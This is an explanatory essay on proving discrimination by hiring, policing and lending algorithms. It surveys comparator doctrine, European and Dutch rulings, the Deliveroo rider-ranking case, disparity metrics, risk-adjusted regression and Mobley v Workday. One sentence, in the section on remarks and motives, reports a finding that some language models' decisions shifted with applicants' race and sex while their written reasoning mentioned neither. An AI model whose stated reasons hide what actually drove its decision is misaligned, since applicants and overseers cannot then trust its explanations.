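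If the analyst's CV mentions maternity leave, a tester in Britain can delete it and rerun the program without needing a male comparator. An unexplained fourteen-month gap is a harder case. British maternity leave lasts at most 52 weeks, so something else must explain about two months of the gap, and the employer can say that its program deducts points for any gap.

### Remarks, motives and other clues

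In 1982 the accounting firm Price Waterhouse considered 88 people for partnership, and Ann Hopkins was the only woman. It put her candidacy on hold. One partner had called her "macho" and another suggested "a course at charm school". A partner who supported her advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. As Goldberg points out, the lower court had found that there were no comparators, but in *Price Waterhouse v Hopkins* (1989) the Supreme Court still accepted that sex stereotypes had played a part in the decision. The firm then had to prove that it would have made the same decision without them, so the counterfactual became the employer's problem. (Congress later made that defence a limit on damages.)

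In *Oncale v Sundowner* (1998), the Supreme Court held unanimously that sexual harassment on an oil platform where only men worked could be sex discrimination.

Most complainants have no remarks as plain as those about Hopkins, so some American courts let them combine smaller pieces of evidence into what judges call a "convincing mosaic". The phrase comes from the 1994 appeal of the woman dismissed for lateness the day before her maternity leave. She lost because she had no comparator and not enough other evidence of discrimination.

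In *Smith v Lockheed-Martin* (2011), Lockheed had fired Anthony Mitten, a white supervisor, for forwarding a racist email about black people, but had only suspended black employees who circulated racist material about white people. The trial judge ruled those employees out as comparators because they were not supervisors. The Eleventh Circuit still let the claim go ahead, based on a mosaic of other evidence. A white worker had murdered black colleagues at another Lockheed plant, which gave the company a motive to be seen punishing white racists, and its managers had used a spreadsheet that listed the race of each employee facing discipline. The same court later let the police detective Jacqueline Lewis continue her case using the same approach.

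In *Tynes v Florida Department of Juvenile Justice* (2023), a jury had found that the department dismissed the head of a detention centre because of her race and sex. The department argued on appeal that her comparators were not similar enough to her. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument because the *McDonnell Douglas* steps organise evidence and do not define discrimination. The court asked instead whether the evidence as a whole would let a reasonable jury find discrimination.

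Courts disagree more about the term "convincing mosaic" than about the approach it describes. The Seventh Circuit, where the term originated, told judges in 2016 to stop treating the mosaic as a separate legal test and to weigh all the evidence together. In *Ames v Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, questioned whether the *McDonnell Douglas* steps are useful at all, but the Supreme Court did not decide that question.

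In a case about hiring software, the mosaic of circumstantial evidence might include the instructions an employer wrote for a language model, emails about which features to switch on, or a column that records a guess at each applicant's sex. A language model's explanation of its decision is much weaker evidence, since Karvonen and Marks found that some models' decisions changed with applicants' race and sex even though their written reasoning mentioned neither.

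### Decisions nobody can explain

The Danish company Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Workers did not know how the company calculated the supplements. A union showed that in two grades men earned on average 6.85 percent more than women. In *Danfoss* (1989) the European Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women in a fairly large group earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate, even if no woman has identified a matching man.

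The barristers Allen and Masters argue in *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2* that the Danfoss principle applies to algorithms. If nobody can say how a program works, its user cannot give a non-discriminatory explanation for its decision and risks losing. This is persuasive for the second stage of a case, when the user has to explain the decision. But a rejected applicant can usually show only that the system is opaque, whereas the women at Danfoss could also show a pay gap.

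In *Meister* (2012), a German company advertising for a software developer twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, without an interview. It would not say whether it had hired anyone. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that refusing to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination. It said national judges should weigh the refusal with other evidence, such as the fact that her qualifications fitted the job. Germany's Federal Labour Court did so in 2013 and dismissed her claim.

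So a defendant's silence helps a complainant in Europe but is not enough to win her case. Legislators can change that. Under the EU's pay transparency directive, an employer that has failed in its duties to disclose pay information must generally prove that it did not discriminate, even if there are no statistics against it. The European Commission proposed something similar for AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. As Xenidis's report for the Council of Europe explains, it would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if the provider or user refused. The applicant would still have had to show that the system's output caused the harm.

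Data protection law may give her more information. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European court held that the woman was entitled to an explanation that let her understand which of her personal data had been used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The court had already decided that a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. That rule would probably cover an employer whose recruiters never open an application that scored 2. Equality bodies have a stronger power under the AI Act, because they can request a high-risk system's documentation and, if it does not show whether discrimination occurred, ask the market regulator to organise testing.

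American complainants have had less success. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court in *Mobley v Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, refused to make the vendor hand over its customers' applicant data. The court also held that the vendor's bias tests were privileged, because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice.

In July 2026, 26 Meta employees tried to stop the company from laying them off. They said its AI tools had selected them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. Meta says people made the decisions. The judge wrote that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened" (Reuters, 2026). According to ifeng Tech (2026), a Chinese outlet relaying Reuters, he refused to issue an emergency order because losing a job was not the irreparable harm such an order requires, and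 the employees' lawyers said he might reconsider if new evidence emerged about the use of AI. He did not decide whether Meta had discriminated. The employees must take their claims to private arbitration, so other workers may never learn what the evidence shows.

### The student and the exam software

A Dutch case shows what can raise a presumption of discrimination when the complainant cannot inspect the software. Robin Pocornie, a student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, sat her exams at home during the pandemic. Proctorio's software checked her webcam for a face before it let her see the questions. It showed messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and she had to log in again several times during exams. She suspected that the software had trouble with her dark skin. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) reports that the Racism and Technology Center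 helped her complain to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions are advisory.

In December 2022, the Institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination. According to its press release, reproduced in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), both sides agreed that the software had sometimes given the complainant trouble. Published research also showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. The Institute let her rely on that general evidence because she had no real chance to examine this program.

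The university had replied that outside researchers had found no sign of discrimination, but the supplier had commissioned that research and it was not public. The university had also searched its login records, but had not properly compared her with other students. The Institute gave it ten weeks to provide better evidence.

In October 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Proctorio's anti-cheating software had not discriminated against a VU Amsterdam student. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023), the university showed that her login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because it had relied on what Proctorio told it under the pressure of the pandemic. But the Institute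 held that the university's slow handling of her complaint was discriminatory, and VU Amsterdam apologized in *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023).

The general evidence concerned face detection and the rebuttal concerned one student, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether Proctorio works equally well for everyone. The rebuttal is also open to question, because proving that glasses and a bad connection contributed to the failure does not rule out that dark skin did too. A better test would have run the software on Pocornie and on light-skinned students with similar glasses, lighting and connections.

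The login records may also understate the problem. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) reports that she said she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face so that the software would recognise her. If the lamp helped, the records would show fewer failures than she would have had without it. Comparing her records with other students' would then take the lamp as given, even though she used it only because the software struggled with her face.

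### Claims with no identified victim

Sometimes nobody complains, because the people affected do not know about the discrimination or never applied. A director of Feryn, a Belgian company that installed garage doors, said publicly that it would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. A public equality body sued without naming anyone the company had rejected. In *Feryn* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that the statement was itself direct discrimination in recruitment, because it would discourage people from applying. The statement also justified presuming that the company's hiring policy discriminated, which Feryn could rebut by showing that it did hire immigrants.

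An employer's written instruction to a language model to avoid older candidates would be similar evidence of policy, but applicants would not normally see it, so it could not discourage them.

Organisations can also challenge a system for its effects. The campaign groups Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about job advertisements on Facebook and won in February 2025 (Prakken d'Oliveira, *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*). The algorithm had shown advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The Institute thought that Meta should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The groups did not have to find a woman who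 missed an advertisement for a mechanic and a similar man who saw it.

In an earlier case, the Dutch dating app Breeze reported itself because it suspected that its matching algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often, although the algorithm had no access to photographs or ethnicity. The Institute concluded in 2023 that this was indirect discrimination and that Breeze must prevent it. But de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, note that the Institute simply accepted Breeze's assumptions. They find the assumptions likely, given research on dating preferences, but neither side had cited such research. The case therefore gives little guidance on how much evidence would be needed against a company that denies discrimination.

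### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

In December 2019 three Italian unions sued the food delivery company Deliveroo in Bologna over the program that decided which riders could book work first. *Counterfactual fairness: The case study of a food delivery platform's reputational-ranking algorithm* (Piccininni, 2022) describes how it worked. Riders booked the coming week's sessions on Mondays. The highest-ranked could book from 11:00, a middle group from 15:00 and the rest from 17:00, when little was left. One rider testified that the top group could book up to 40 hours and the bottom group one or two.

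Two indexes, reliability and participation, determined the ranking. A rider's reliability score fell if they booked a session but did not log in from the right area within 15 minutes of its start. Participation depended on how many sessions the rider had booked at busy times, such as weekend evenings. A rider who missed a booked session to go on strike could therefore drop to a lower group.

Deliveroo never gave the court the details of the algorithm, but witnesses and documents were enough to establish that going on strike could lower a rider's ranking. On 31 December 2020 the court ruled that the system, which Deliveroo had already stopped using, discriminated indirectly because it treated absence for a strike, illness or childcare in the same way as absence for no good reason.

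The dispute was largely about what to hold constant. Write *A* = 1 if a rider strikes, *X* = 1 if the rider turns up on time, and *S* for the score. The background factors *U* cover everything else:

*X* = *g*(*A*, *U*ₓ)

*S* = *f*(*X*, *U*ₛ)

Deliveroo said that its program was blind to the reasons for absence, and that a striker who logged in would lose no points even without delivering anything. That comparison holds *X* constant, so striking has no effect on *S*. The judge answered that striking means not turning up, so the right comparison was with a rider who did not strike and therefore did turn up. The dissenters in *Purvis* similarly compared the excluded pupil with one who was not violent. The judge also noted that the program already protected riders from losing points after an accident at work or a fault in the app, so its blindness to strikes was Deliveroo's choice rather than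 a technical limit.

Italian law allowed a hypothetical comparison, because its definition of direct discrimination covers how another person "would be" treated. But the court found indirect discrimination, so the unions did not need to compare any striker with a real or hypothetical colleague.

Piccininni concludes that the court's reasoning matches counterfactual fairness, and that one can sometimes show that a program is unfair without data or knowledge of how it works. He acknowledges that he is interpreting the judgment, but a legal scholar independently identified the same causal links. The case was unusually easy because a rider can choose whether to strike, so nobody has to imagine changing a person's race, and because everyone knew that a missed session lowered the score. The rejected analyst does not know what lowered hers.

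### Disadvantage in place of matching

Canada's Supreme Court has loosened the comparison it requires in all equality claims under the country's constitution. In *Withler v Canada* (2011), two widows challenged a death benefit for the families of federal employees that shrank by 10 percent for each year the employee had lived past a set age. The lower courts had focused largely on finding the right comparator group. The Supreme Court abandoned the mirror comparator it had required of Betty Hodge. It said judges should ask whether a law draws a distinction on a protected ground, and whether that distinction creates a disadvantage by perpetuating prejudice or stereotyping.

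The widows still lost because the court looked at the benefits as a package and found that a smaller death benefit suited the needs of older families, who relied more on pensions. Relaxing the comparator requirement lets a court hear the complaint, but the court still has to decide whether the difference in treatment is justified.

The approach ought to help people who complain about a combination of attributes. Atrey (2018), in *Comparison in intersectional discrimination*, counts the possible comparators for a disabled black woman. They include a non-disabled white man, a disabled black man and a non-disabled black woman. With *N* attributes, each with two values, there are

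2ᴺ − 1

possible comparators, so three attributes give seven. Courts have had no consistent way to choose between them. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), five black women said that the company's seniority rules had cost them their jobs because it had hired no black women before 1964. The court pointed out that General Motors had hired women, who were white, and dealt with race separately. In *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), the English Court of Appeal insisted on separate evidence for race and for sex. Section 14 of the Equality Act would allow claims for two attributes combined, but no government has brought it into force.

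Atrey finds that Canadian judges are just as particular about comparators under the flexible approach. She prefers the method of the South African Constitutional Court in *Hassam v Jacobs* (2009), which concerned a widow from a polygynous Muslim marriage who could not inherit when her husband left no will. The court compared her disadvantage with that of several groups of widows, including those from monogamous Muslim marriages and from polygynous marriages under African customary law, looking for both similarities and differences.

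Courts find it hard to examine seven comparators, but a tester with access to a program can easily run all seven versions. These tests would expose a hiring program that behaved as General Motors was said to have done. The program would reject a black woman but hire the same applicant as a white woman or a black man, even though the company's totals for women and for black people looked acceptable. The tester should still change race and sex together, since in some cases, like the Finnish credit example with the higher pass mark, neither change alone is enough to reverse the decision.

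### Whether a court can avoid comparison altogether

Legislators in Britain and parts of Australia have tried to remove the comparator by replacing "less favourable" treatment with "unfavourable" treatment. Campbell and Smith doubt that this works. On the most common reading, treatment is unfavourable if it sets back a person's interests. Dismissal does that no matter what happened to anyone else, so no comparator is needed. But this reading covers too much, since refusing someone a pay rise or jailing them for a crime also sets back their interests.

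An Australian tribunal suggested in 2010 that treatment is unfavourable if it is worse than the person could reasonably expect. Campbell and Smith think the right reading of "unfavourable" depends on why discrimination is wrong. If it is wrong because it is unjust, and the injustice lies in a comparison between people, as the legal philosopher John Gardner held, the test again requires a comparator.

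One reply is that the law also requires the treatment to be because of the attribute, which rules out most pay disputes and prison sentences. But *Williams* (2018), the British case on section 15, shows that the difficulty is real. Mr Williams had cut his hours because of his disability and then retired through ill health at 38. His employer's scheme based his enhanced pension on his part-time salary, and he argued that this was unfavourable. The Supreme Court disagreed, since he received the pension at that age only because he was disabled. Nobody had to name a comparator, but his argument depended on comparing him with a full-time colleague who became too ill to work, and the court's answer depended on comparing him with a colleague who had no pension at all.

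The legal scholars Deborah Hellman and Kenneth Simons disagree about whether discrimination is always comparative. In *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016), Hellman finds two ideas in American law. On the comparative idea, whether the state has wronged someone depends on how it treats others. On the independent idea, it does not, and her example is the right not to be confined to a gender role by officials. The choice between these ideas affects the remedy. A judge who sentences two equally guilty people to five and ten years can cure the inequality by raising one sentence or lowering the other, but someone with an independent right to a five-year sentence must get five years.

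Simons (2016), in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, argues that discrimination is necessarily comparative because it means making unjustified distinctions between people. Gender roles are an example, because they consist of expecting different things of men and women. He also considers the claim that officials must never take race into account. He argues that a white applicant who objects to a university's use of race is really objecting to losing a place, and would have no complaint without that disadvantage.

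Simons seems right that stereotyping involves a comparison. Hopkins's partners faulted her for manners they would have accepted in a man, so their remarks implicitly compared her with men. But a complainant does not have to find a comparator. Hopkins did not have to find an abrasive man whom the firm had promoted, and Simons's definition covers how others would have been treated as well as how they were.

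The hardest case for Simons is one he raises himself, in which a tax office makes black people file two weeks before white people in one year and two weeks after them in the next. Nobody loses overall, but the rule is still troubling. He explains this by the history of racial categories in America, which he counts as a concern about equality. Software would raise the same problem if a hiring program guessed every applicant's race from a photograph, stored the guess and never used it. A swap test would find nothing, because changing an applicant's race would not change the score. A tester who thinks the labelling is wrong in itself would have to look for the stored label.

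## Measuring unjustified gaps between groups

An indirect discrimination claim does not need an individual comparator, because anyone who holds the records can count how many men and women a program advances. Most disagreement is about which facts would justify a difference between the groups.

Suppose that 400 men and 400 women apply to the employer that rejected her. Half of each sex pass a skills test. Forty of the men and 160 of the women have had a career break, and breaks are equally common among those who pass the test and those who fail it. The program uses the test and the break, and has no information about anyone's sex. With invented figures, the results might be these:

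| Applicants compared | Men who advance | Women who advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | 46% | 34% |
| **Those who passed the test** | 73.5% | 54% |
| **Those who failed the test** | 18.5% | 14% |
| **Those without a career break** | 50% | 50% |
| **Those with a career break** | 10% | 10% |

The top row gives the raw gap, 12 percentage points. Under a rule of thumb in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, American agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Here the ratio is 34/46, or 0.74, which is below that threshold.

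Computer scientists like the four-fifths rule because a program can check it. Sargeant and Magnusson complain that some of them mistake it for a legal definition of discrimination, which it has never been. The rule can also mislead when selection rates are high or applicants are few. A program that advances 96 percent of men and 90 percent of women passes with a ratio of 0.94, although it rejects women at two and a half times the rate of men. If only four men and four women apply, a single decision can change whether the program passes.

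The other rows show the gap conditional on some factor. Among people who passed the test, the gap is wider than the raw one, but it disappears among people with the same history of career breaks. An employer that may count a career break against someone therefore has no gap to justify, while an employer that may rely only on the test has to justify the wider one, although the program and the applicants are the same in both cases. Courts make the same choice of factors in individual claims when they decide which circumstances are material.

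### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose a standard way of reporting such comparisons to European courts. Take everyone who shares some set of attributes *R*, such as having no career break. Let *A_R* be the proportion of women among those whom the program advances, and *D_R* the proportion of women among those whom it rejects. There is a conditional demographic disparity if

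*D_R* > *A_R*

In the example, women make up 42.5 percent of the people who advance and 55 percent of those rejected. Among people without a career break, they make up 40 percent of each group.

The Berkeley admissions figures show that the choice of *R* can reverse a gap between groups. In the published records of six departments, women were 32 percent of the applicants admitted and 46 percent of those rejected. When Wachter and colleagues conditioned on department, weighting each one by its number of applicants, women were 42 percent of those admitted and 40 percent of those rejected, a slight advantage.

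Some European judgments have used a cruder test, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance. A rule fails this test only if the protected group makes up most of the people it disadvantages. Women were less than half of Berkeley's rejected applicants, so the raw figures would pass. The test is weakest at protecting small minorities. A company with 100 white and 10 black employees could disadvantage all 10 black employees and still pass by disadvantaging 10 white employees too. A company could also divide women into subgroups, such as black women and white women, until none was large enough to form a majority of those disadvantaged.

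Wachter and colleagues do not want their measure to become an automatic test, because they think EU law is deliberately hard to automate. The directives set no threshold for an unlawful gap. Judges decide case by case which people the rule affects, which groups to compare, what evidence to admit and how much disparity is too much, and their answers depend partly on the harm and the group's history. A developer who fixed a threshold in code would be making a political decision that belongs to the courts. Judges are therefore meant to use the measure to see how large the disparity is, then decide for themselves whether it is unlawful.

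They also warn against searching every possible *R* for a disparity. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million subgroups, and an unbiased program will look biased in some of them by chance.

Under this division of labour, somebody has to choose *R* before the judge sees a figure, and the company usually has the data. The employer in the example could truthfully report no disparity conditional on career breaks, and a judge who saw only that figure would not know what the skills test would have revealed. A court would do better to ask for the raw gap and several conditional ones, with a reason for each factor.

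### When controlling for more hides the gap

It is tempting to settle the matter by controlling for everything. Researchers often do this with a regression that includes every recorded fact, known as a kitchen-sink regression. In the example it would be

P(advance) = α + β × woman + γ × career break + …

and β would be zero, because the break accounts for the whole difference. Without the break in the equation, β is −0.12.

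Controlling for a challenged criterion can hide the disparity it causes, a problem the legal scholar Ian Ayres called included-variable bias. He illustrated it with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court established liability for disparate impact. Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many of its black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap by removing the effect of the rule that the Court had to judge.

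Controlling for too little causes the opposite error. If fewer women than men had passed a test that did predict good work, the raw gap would overstate the unjustified part. Whether to control for a fact depends on whether it bears on a legitimate aim of the decision, which is often disputed. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a postcode, which is a sensible input for insuring a house against floods but should not affect a university application. Ayres suggested including every variable but capping each coefficient at a justifiable level, though that level is hard to set in practice.

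### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, use data to set the cap. They let each fact count only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision-maker legitimately cares about. They demonstrated the method on New York police stops of pedestrians, some of whom were frisked. Officers may frisk someone only if they believe the person has a weapon, so the legitimate aim is clear.

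1. **Estimate the risk.** Use all the available information, including proxies for race, to estimate each person's probability of carrying a weapon. If *W* = 1 means that the person has one and *X* is what the officer knows, the risk is *R* = P(*W* = 1 | *X*).
2. **Compare people at equal risk.** Regress the decision to frisk on the estimated risk and the person's group, and on nothing else:

   P(frisk) = β_group + β_R × *R*

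The measure of disparate impact is the difference between two groups' coefficients, for example *d* = β_black − β_white. To test its sensitivity, an analyst can suppose that the estimated risks are wrong by some average amount ε and calculate the smallest and largest values that *d* could then have.

Proxies can be included in the first step, because a fact that does not predict whether someone has a weapon will hardly change the estimate. Duke Power's diploma rule would not have been justified under this method, because knowing whether employees had diplomas would have made little difference to an estimate of how well they worked.

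The data covered 2.2 million stops between 2008 and 2011. The researchers trained the risk model on people whom officers frisked during the roughly one million stops of the first two years and applied it to all 1.2 million stops of the last two. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. They found a weapon in only 1.7 percent of frisks.

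| What the comparison adjusts for | Extra chance of a frisk for black and Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 13 to 14 percentage points |
| **Every fact recorded before the frisk** | 3 to 4 points |
| **Estimated risk of carrying a weapon** | about 15 points |

The kitchen-sink figure is so low partly because the regression controls for things officers recorded, such as "furtive movements", that were associated with race but were poor predictors of a weapon. Controlling for them treats weak reasons as good ones. The risk-adjusted gap is slightly larger than the raw gap because the white pedestrians officers stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed.

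That last finding calls for some caution because nobody knows whether the people officers did not frisk had weapons. If officers frisked white pedestrians mainly when they noticed something that the form did not record, the model would overestimate the risk posed by the white pedestrians they did not frisk, which would exaggerate the adjusted gap. To gauge how large such errors might be, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 important items about the circumstances of each stop and re-estimated the risks. The estimates moved by 0.7 percentage points on average, a little under half of the 1.7 percent base rate. Even if the real errors were that large, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points for both groups.

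A single number can also hide how the gap between groups changes with risk. At low levels of risk, officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than black pedestrians, and at high levels they did the reverse. Whether one group was worse off overall depends on how one averages across risk levels, and Jung and colleagues know of no legal rule for doing so. Their regression assumes the same slope for risk in every group, which makes the sensitivity calculation possible but prevents the regression from capturing this kind of reversal.

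### Why the outcome has to be measured fairly

The method depends above all on an unbiased measure of the outcome. Weapon possession suits it well, because a person either has a weapon or does not, whatever an officer thinks of them. Jung and colleagues suggest using productivity for hiring and the amount repaid for lending. Repayment is fairly easy to record, but productivity is harder, and employers usually measure it with ratings and promotions that managers decide.

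Suppose men and women who pass the skills test do equally good work, but managers rate 90 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women as good. A model trained on the ratings will estimate that these women, or people whose records resemble theirs, are less productive. Because of the managers' bias, the second step will then treat part of the 19.5-point gap among test-passers as justified. Collecting more information about each applicant would, if anything, make this worse, since the model would get better at predicting the biased ratings.

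The sensitivity analysis can allow for this in principle, because ε covers errors of any origin. However, the researchers chose a plausible ε by deleting information, which shows the possible effect of missing data but not how unfairly managers rate women. Sargeant and Magnusson describe the general problem as a mismatch between the true outcome *y* and the substitute *ỹ* that the modeller can record. They think using *ỹ* might itself be discriminatory if the mismatch differs between groups of people who are alike in legitimate respects.

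Even with a perfect outcome measure, risk adjustment does not settle whether a gap is fair. If career breaks made people somewhat less productive, risk adjustment would count the resulting gap as justified. Someone who thinks employers should not pass the cost of childcare on to mothers would object, much as a modeller using path-specific fairness might refuse to treat experience as a fair route. Jung and colleagues measure how far a gap exceeds what risk explains, which does not require explaining why groups differ in risk.

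The method may be impossible to apply to college admissions, because colleges have several goals and no agreed way to combine them.

### Comparing errors instead of decisions

Sargeant and Magnusson work from British law and look at whether a model's mistakes fall unequally. Write π for the true probability that someone will, say, default on a loan, given all the facts that really matter, and π̂ for the model's estimate. The estimation error is

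ε = π̂ − π

(This ε belongs to one person, unlike the average error in the sensitivity analysis.) With *x_p* for the protected attribute and *x_l* for the legitimate features, conditional estimation parity requires that

E[ε | *x_p*, *x_l*] = E[ε | *x_l*]

In words, among people with the same legitimate features, the average error must not depend on the protected attribute.

Suppose that 10 percent of women and 14 percent of men with identical legitimate records would default. A model that predicts 12 percent for everybody shows no conditional demographic disparity if the lender applies one cut-off. But it overestimates the women's risk by 2 points and underestimates the men's by 2, so it fails estimation parity. A model that predicts 10 percent for women and 14 percent for men is correct on average for both sexes, but the lender will turn down more men. When the true probabilities are the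 same for both groups, the two measures are equivalent.

Sargeant and Magnusson prefer their measure because they think British law accepts that groups sometimes really differ, and that forcing predictions to be equal can harm the people the law protects. They also sensibly hold the modeller responsible for error from poor data or a badly chosen model, but treat chance in people's lives as nobody's fault.

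The drawback is that nobody observes π. A lender can compare predicted and actual default rates for each group, but only for borrowers it accepted, and only if it records default in the same way for everyone. Conditional demographic disparity doesn't require true outcomes, which is why Wachter and colleagues think it suits so many kinds of case, but it cannot distinguish a real difference between groups from a mistaken one.

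A model can also pass a test of estimation error and still be unlawful. The model that predicted 10 and 14 percent might have done so by using sex. Insurers in the EU used to set premiums by sex, based on accurate statistics, until the European Court of Justice ended the practice from 2012. A rejected man in this example could likewise claim direct discrimination.

### What a gap cannot prove about one person

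Suppose the analyst passed the skills test and was one of the 264 women the program rejected in the example. If the program had advanced women at the men's rate, 48 more of them would have gone through, but we can't tell from the figures which 48. Most of the 264 would have been rejected either way, and the rule did not harm a woman who had no career break and did badly on the test.

Statistics for a narrower group give better evidence about an individual woman's rejection. Of the 80 women who passed the test and had a career break, the program advanced 12. It would have advanced 64 at the rate it applied to people who passed and had no break, so at least 52 of the 68 women it rejected lost their place because of the break. That is strong evidence about the break. But a man with the same record would have had the same poor chance, so a rejected woman still cannot show that the program rejected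 her for being a woman.

As Sargeant and Magnusson explain, a woman bringing an indirect discrimination claim in Britain must identify a practice and show that it puts women, including her, at a particular disadvantage. She need not prove why it does so, or that it harms every woman. Since 2024, a man who suffers the same disadvantage can bring a claim too. The employer may then try to justify the practice. In a direct discrimination claim, a gap between groups is at most circumstantial evidence that may help shift the burden of proof.

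A decision-maker can discriminate against individuals even when outcome rates are equal across groups, as *Bostock* shows. A group can also have a claim despite equal final rates if an earlier stage was unequal. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that one stage of a selection process can have an unlawful disparate impact on a group even if the whole process favours that group.

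### The American retreat from disparate impact

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must first identify a particular employment practice that causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

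The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in an opinion requested by the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination. The opinion found that the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, according to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice "Declares" EEOC's Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* (2026). The department objects that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. It argues that a disparity should lead to liability only when it gives rise to "a strong inference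 of intentional discrimination", as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

The opinion does not bind courts or private litigants, and a later administration could withdraw it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that employers can still face liability under Title VII, though defendants can be expected to borrow the department's arguments. State law also still applies, and Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

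The Justice Department's reading would be especially hard to apply to software, which has no motives. An applicant would have to argue that the gap was evidence of the motives of the people who chose or configured the software, but most employers who buy a scoring tool have never seen the gaps in its scores.

### *Mobley v Workday*

The most important test of the doctrine against AI is a private lawsuit over screening software from Workday, a human resources vendor. Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used the software and that all of them had rejected him. Others have since joined the suit, which alleges discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

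In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over from across the country sue together, describing Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two appeals courts have held. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). She dismissed the claims under California law and one woman's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again.

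The applicants amended their complaint, and on 22 June 2026 Lin let most of it stand. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California law can apply even to out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs, because Workday allegedly did the screening from its California headquarters. She also kept the disability claim, which alleges that the software uses "proxy indicators" of illness such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately, reasoning that an early appeal would not bring the case closer to its end (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

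No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday says that the tools look only at qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions. This defense is stronger against a claim of direct discrimination than one of disparate impact, because a tool that penalizes employment gaps can appear to judge qualifications and still mostly disadvantage people who have been ill.

The next dispute is whether the applicants form a group at all. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age action, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer switches them on and configures them separately. More than 11,500 organisations use the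 software. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

If each customer's settings produce a different gap, a single figure for all of Workday's applicants could be as misleading as the raw figure for Berkeley. But the applicants can hardly calculate a gap for each customer, because the court has denied them the customers' applicant data.

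### Are algorithmic gaps easier to prove?

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate impact law is better suited to algorithmic decisions than to human ones. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a huge sex discrimination case failed because thousands of managers had made their own decisions, and the Supreme Court could find no single practice behind the results. An algorithm is a single practice, and an expert can test it by running it on a set of applications and counting the results by race, even if nobody understands the model. An employer that cannot explain its software will also struggle to prove business necessity.

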